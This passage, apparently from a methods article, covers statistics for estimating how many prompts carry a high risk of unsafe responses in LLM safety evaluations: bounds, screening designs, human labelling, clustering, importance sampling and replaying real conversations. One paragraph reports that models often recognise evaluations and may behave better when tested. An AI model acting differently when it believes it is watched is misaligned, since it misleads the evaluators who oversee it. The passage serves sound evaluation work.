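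With 20 responses per prompt and a threshold of 10%, a prompt whose failure rate is exactly 10% has an 87.8% chance of failing at least once, h(1), and a 0.04% chance of failing eight or more times, h(8). If 2% of prompts fail at least once and 1.2% fail eight or more times, the share of prompts with a failure rate of at least 10%, W(10%), is between about 1.2% and 2.3%, before sampling error.

The best k depends on how rare the risky prompts are. With k = 6, h(k) is 1.1%, so safer prompts could account for nearly all of the 1.2%. A high k avoids this but misses prompts just above the threshold. A prompt with a risk of exactly 10% has only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of reaching eight failures.

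The upper bound is sometimes useful only with j above 1. Suppose that 2% of prompts fail 30% of the time, and the judge flags 1% of responses to the other prompts, rightly or wrongly. With 100 responses per prompt, about 64% of prompts get at least one flag, so the upper bound for j = 1 is useless. With j = 6 the bound is 2.2%, because hardly any of the other prompts get six or more flags.

Evaluators should choose the threshold t based on what that risk would mean in practice. For example, at a risk of 10%, a user who sends the same prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. A much lower threshold requires many more responses per prompt to give a useful bound. If 2% of prompts fail at least once in 20 responses, the upper bound on the share of prompts with a risk of 1% or more is 11%.

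### Adding confidence limits

In a random sample of N independent prompts, the number that fail at least j times and the number that fail at least k times each follow a binomial distribution. The evaluator replaces the observed share in the upper bound with its 97.5% upper confidence limit, and the observed share in the lower bound with its 97.5% lower confidence limit. Each limit is wrong in at most 2.5% of samples, so the interval contains W(t) in at least 95% of samples. This guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses t, j and k before seeing the results.

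If 20 of 1,000 prompts fail at least once and 12 fail eight times or more, the interval for the subgroup's size runs from 0.6% to 3.5%. With the same shares among 10,000 prompts, it runs from 1.0% to 2.6%. Adding prompts can't narrow it beyond 1.2% to 2.3%, but adding responses per prompt can.

The method also gives an upper bound when no responses fail. If an evaluator samples 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.34% of prompts in the population have a failure risk of 10% or more.

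### More prompts or more responses

Suppose an evaluator can collect 20,000 responses. The next table compares five ways to allocate them if 2% of prompts have a 30% risk of failure, the others never fail, and the threshold is 10%. The last column assumes that the observed counts equal their expected values, rounded to whole prompts.

| Design | Bounds with unlimited prompts | 95% interval with about 20,000 responses |
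|---|---|---|
| 4,000 prompts, 5 responses each | 0.02% to 4.1% | 0% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 prompts, 20 responses each | 0.5% to 2.3% | 0.1% to 3.5% |
| 200 prompts, 100 responses each | 1.9% to 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 3,000 prompts, 5 responses each, then 100 more for each prompt that failed | 1.6% to 4.1% | 1.2% to 5.4% |
| 900 prompts, 20 responses each, then 100 more for each prompt that failed | 1.9% to 2.3% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

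An evaluator can't tell a 30% risk from one just under 10% with five responses per prompt, but easily can with 100. Even then, a sample of 200 prompts contains only about four risky ones, and that number varies a lot by chance.

The best design for estimating W(t) is a poor one for estimating the average score. If new prompts cost nothing, a fixed number of responses gives the most precise average when each prompt gets one response. In this example, the average is 0.6%, and its standard error is 0.05 percentage points with 20,000 prompts, 0.14 with 1,000 and 0.30 with 200. For agents, however, building a new scenario can cost more than running an existing one 20 times.

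### Screening before deep sampling

The last two designs in the table first screen all prompts, then collect more responses to those that fail. In the design with 900 prompts, about 18 fail the screen, and the follow-up adds only 1,800 responses. Compared with collecting 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, this design raises the lower limit from 0.1% to 1.1% and barely changes the upper limit.

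A screen misses every prompt that happens not to fail in it. For a prompt with risk p₁ and a screen of m responses, the probability of a miss is (1 − p₁)ᵐ:

| Responses in the screen | Missed if p₁ = 0.3 | Missed if p₁ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 36% |

A short screen is enough for prompts that fail often. To miss fewer than 5% of the prompts that fail 5% of the time, the screen would need 59 responses per prompt.

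The evaluator should estimate the suspects' risks from the follow-up responses alone. A prompt becomes a suspect by failing, so its screening results overstate its risk. For example, prompts with a true risk of 5% that fail at least once in five screening responses fail in 22% of those responses on average.

The follow-up also lets the evaluator correct for at-risk prompts that the screen missed. If a suspect's risk is estimated at r, prompts like it had a probability of 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ of failing the screen, so the evaluator weights it by the inverse of that probability. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 prompts have a risk of 30%. A five-response screen would find about 50 of them, and each would count as 1.2 prompts, giving an estimated total of about 60. If the risk were 5%, the screen would find about 14, and each would count as 4.4 prompts. The estimate would then depend heavily on how many prompts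 the screen happened to find and how precisely their risks were estimated.

A safer check is to give the same follow-up to a random sample of the prompts that passed. In the case with a risk of 5%, about 46 of the 2,986 prompts that passed would be risky, so a random sample of 200 would contain about three risky prompts.

### Human labels on a random subset

All these counts depend on the judge's accuracy. Bounds on its error rates give bounds on the share of unsafe responses, but only if those error rates apply to the model under test. Evaluators can make sure they do by having people label a random sample of the responses in the evaluation.

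In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, 200 are unsafe, and the judge flags 160 of these along with 98 safe ones. Suppose the evaluators can pay for 1,000 human labels. If they draw all 1,000 at random, their estimate of the unsafe share has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. They can instead label all 258 flagged responses and a random 742 of the 9,742 that the judge passed. The unsafe responses among those flagged make up exactly 1.6% of the total, so the evaluators only need to estimate the judge's misses from the random 742. The standard error falls to 0.22 points, and a simple random sample would need about 2,900 labels to match it.

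This estimate makes no assumption about the judge's errors, and a poor judge only makes it less precise. But the 742 passed responses contain only about three unsafe ones, so the evaluators should use exact binomial limits instead of adding and subtracting two standard errors. They must also draw these responses at random. If reviewers choose the ones that look doubtful, the labels can't be used to estimate how many unsafe responses the judge missed overall.

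To estimate W(t), the evaluators also need to find harmless prompts on which the judge repeatedly raises false alarms. They could find these by collecting five human labels for each of the 18 suspects in the 900-prompt design, which would take only 90 labels.

### Topics and clusters as visible groups

A failing group is hard to measure mainly because nobody knows which prompts belong to it. If failures vary with something evaluators can observe, such as topic or language, they can count the group directly. Suppose 1,000 prompts cover 50 topics equally, and the model fails 30% of the time on one topic and never on the others. With five responses per prompt, that topic's 20 prompts produce about 30 failures in 100 responses. Those 100 responses are enough to establish the topic's risk, even though five are too few to establish the risk of any single prompt.

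When prompts have no topic labels, software can group them by meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for clusters in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. Their statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strong clusters, was between 0.61 and 0.90 in every case.

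Their statistical model gives all prompts in a cluster the same probability of success and treats the number of clusters as unknown. They tried it on four sets of security tests, with 25 responses per prompt from each of two small language models. Its average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of models without clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, a standard error that ignored the clusters would be 2.4 times too small.

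The clustered model also changes what the average means, because it weights clusters equally. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts are variants of one request that always fails, and the other 20 are unrelated requests that never do. The average over prompts is 80%, while the average over the 21 clusters is about 5%. In one of the tests by Llewellyn and colleagues, the ordinary average was 31%, the clustered model gave 26%, and clusters based on human labels gave 20%. An evaluator who wants W(t) as a share of prompts has to weight each cluster by its number of prompts.

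The assumption that all prompts in a cluster carry equal risk is doubtful for safety failures. Angell and colleagues tested reworded requests whose risks were very different from those of the originals, but which would probably fall into the same clusters. Evaluators therefore still need counts for each prompt.

Searching many clusters can also mislead an evaluator, because a few will stand out by chance. Retesting a suspicious topic on new prompts shows whether it stood out by chance. Clustering by topic can't reveal a failing group spread evenly over all topics, however fine the clusters are.

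### Importance sampling for very low risks

At a threshold such as one in 10,000, ordinary repetition becomes very expensive. A prompt with exactly that risk has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 500 responses. Importance sampling draws the responses from another distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives response x, each response gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and

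risk = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x is unsafe, 0 if not]

Suppose a response has a 0.01% chance of being unsafe under p and a 10% chance under q, and every unsafe response has the same weight, 0.001. Among 500 draws from q, about 50 are unsafe. Their weights add to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct risk of 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 responses for the same precision.

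In practice the weights vary greatly between responses, which reduces the gain. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For each of their 313 harmful requests, they used 1,000 responses instead of 10,000.

Angell and colleagues' comparison is weakest for the lowest risks, where importance sampling would be most useful. For a risk of one in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary responses contain only one failure on average, so the reference values were imprecise. The researchers acknowledge this and left out requests with no failures in the reference sample. The alternative distribution q must cover every way the tested model fails. If q almost never produces one kind of failure, most samples will miss it and underestimate the risk. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model.

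Pernice and Aranguri report that a related method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to predict which prompts with no failures in 100 responses would fail at least once in 100,000. They tested one small model and measured how well the method ranked prompts, not how accurately it estimated each risk. Their results therefore support using it to choose prompts for follow-up more strongly than using it to estimate W(t).

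### Which prompts the share describes

W(t) is always a share of the population from which the evaluators drew their prompts. Software reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It estimates reliability for each kind of task, then combines the estimates, weighting each by how often users request that kind of task.

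The same weighting works for W(t). Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts concern medicines, and that 4% of these have a risk of 10% or more, while none of the other prompts do. Then W(10%) is 2% for the benchmark. If 1% of users' prompts concern medicines, W(10%) is 0.04% for users. This calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts about medicines resemble users' prompts about them, which is often false because people who build benchmarks tend to look for difficult cases.

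Weighting cannot correct for conditions that the evaluation never included. Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that finding errors planted in published biology lab protocols does not show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment. Similarly, a W(t) measured on single questions may not hold for the same questions late in a long conversation.

### Replaying real conversations

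Developers can test models on prompts much closer to those that users send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts from recent conversations with an older model. OpenAI removes identifying details and the older model's response, has the new model write a replacement, and measures how often the new responses show unwanted behaviour. After release, OpenAI measures the same rates in real traffic.

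OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before release, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 messages means a prediction of about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. Where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the method predicted the direction and the new rate better than OpenAI's deliberately challenging prompts did. This is good evidence that prompts selected for difficulty are a poor basis for estimating how common a failure is.

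In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also object that models can generally recognise evaluations as tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% for traditional test sets. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, all the bounds above will be too low for real use, however many responses the evaluators collect.

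Outside researchers can try the method on public conversations, such as those in WildChat. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. OpenAI found that using the most recent conversations reduced the error from changes in use. It also found that much of the remaining error came from imperfect imitation of the real environment, including tools such as web search.

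The published rates are averages over messages, so they don't show whether failures are concentrated in a few conversations. But a developer can generate many responses to the same conversation, which is impossible with real traffic. Suppose a replay of 100,000 conversations produces ten unsafe responses, and the developer then generates 100 more responses for each of those ten conversations. If nearly all the new responses are unsafe, those few conversations trigger the failure reliably. If every conversation had the same 0.01% risk, the 1,000 new responses would probably contain no failures.

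Intermediate results also help bound the subgroup's size. A conversation's chance of being among the ten is proportional to its risk, so the average failure rate in the new responses estimates c₂/c₁, the ratio of the second moment of risk to the first. If this rate is 40%, the earlier lower bound c₁²/c₂ is 0.01%/0.4, so at least 0.025% of conversations can produce the failure, ignoring sampling error. The new responses increase the total number by only 1%.

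### What a report should contain

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that evaluations inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of the model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. A single safe/unsafe verdict leaves out severity, but evaluators can keep some of that information by reporting W(t) twice, once for any unsafe response and once for severe ones only.

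Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure both harm and overrefusal (refusing reasonable requests). A report should count the two separately, because fitting a mixture model to combined counts can produce a misleading group.

The most useful thing to publish is the number of failures for each prompt. Developers who need to keep their prompts secret can instead publish a table of how many prompts failed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m times. With m = 20 responses per prompt, the table has only 21 numbers and reveals nothing about the prompts' content, but it is enough to calculate the bounds for any threshold, estimate the moments of prompt risk and fit any binomial mixture.

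Several other items determine how far readers can trust these calculations:

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The source of the prompts and the method of selection | To know which population W(t) describes |
| Failure counts by topic and by template | To allow for prompts that fail together, and to apply other weights |
| m, the temperature, the model version and the treatment of technical errors | To judge whether the responses were independent and comparable |
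| Human labels set against the judge's verdicts, and how the evaluators chose which responses to label | To correct for false alarms and misses |
| t, j and k, and whether the evaluators chose them in advance | To know whether the confidence limits are valid |

Reports should give the raw counts from the human labels for each category of harm, so that readers can work out how precisely the judge's error rates are estimated and how much the rates differ between categories.

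A report that gives a mixture estimate of w should show how the estimate changes with the number and shape of the components. Suppose that 1% of prompts have a risk of 60%, another 1% have a risk of 30%, and the rest almost never fail. A model with three groups will put the worst group at 1%, while a model with two may combine the risky prompts into one group of 2% with a risk of about 45%. Both models put 2% of prompts at a risk of 10% or more. But the three-group model puts 1% above a risk of 50% and the two-group model puts none there, so a reader who saw only the two-group fit would not know that some prompts fail more than half the time.

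The shape of the components needs the same treatment. Evaluators can fit binomial groups, a single Beta distribution, and a Beta distribution combined with a separate group, and report the value of W(t) from each beside the bounds. A value outside the confidence interval is a sign that the model fits badly. If all the values lie inside the interval but far apart, the data are not enough to choose between them.

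Bayesian estimates also depend on the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues repeat their analysis with several priors and report the range of results. In the earlier example with 2 of 200 prompts in the failing group, beta priors with a first parameter from 0.5 to 3 and a second parameter of 1 give posterior means for w from 1.2% to 2.5%.
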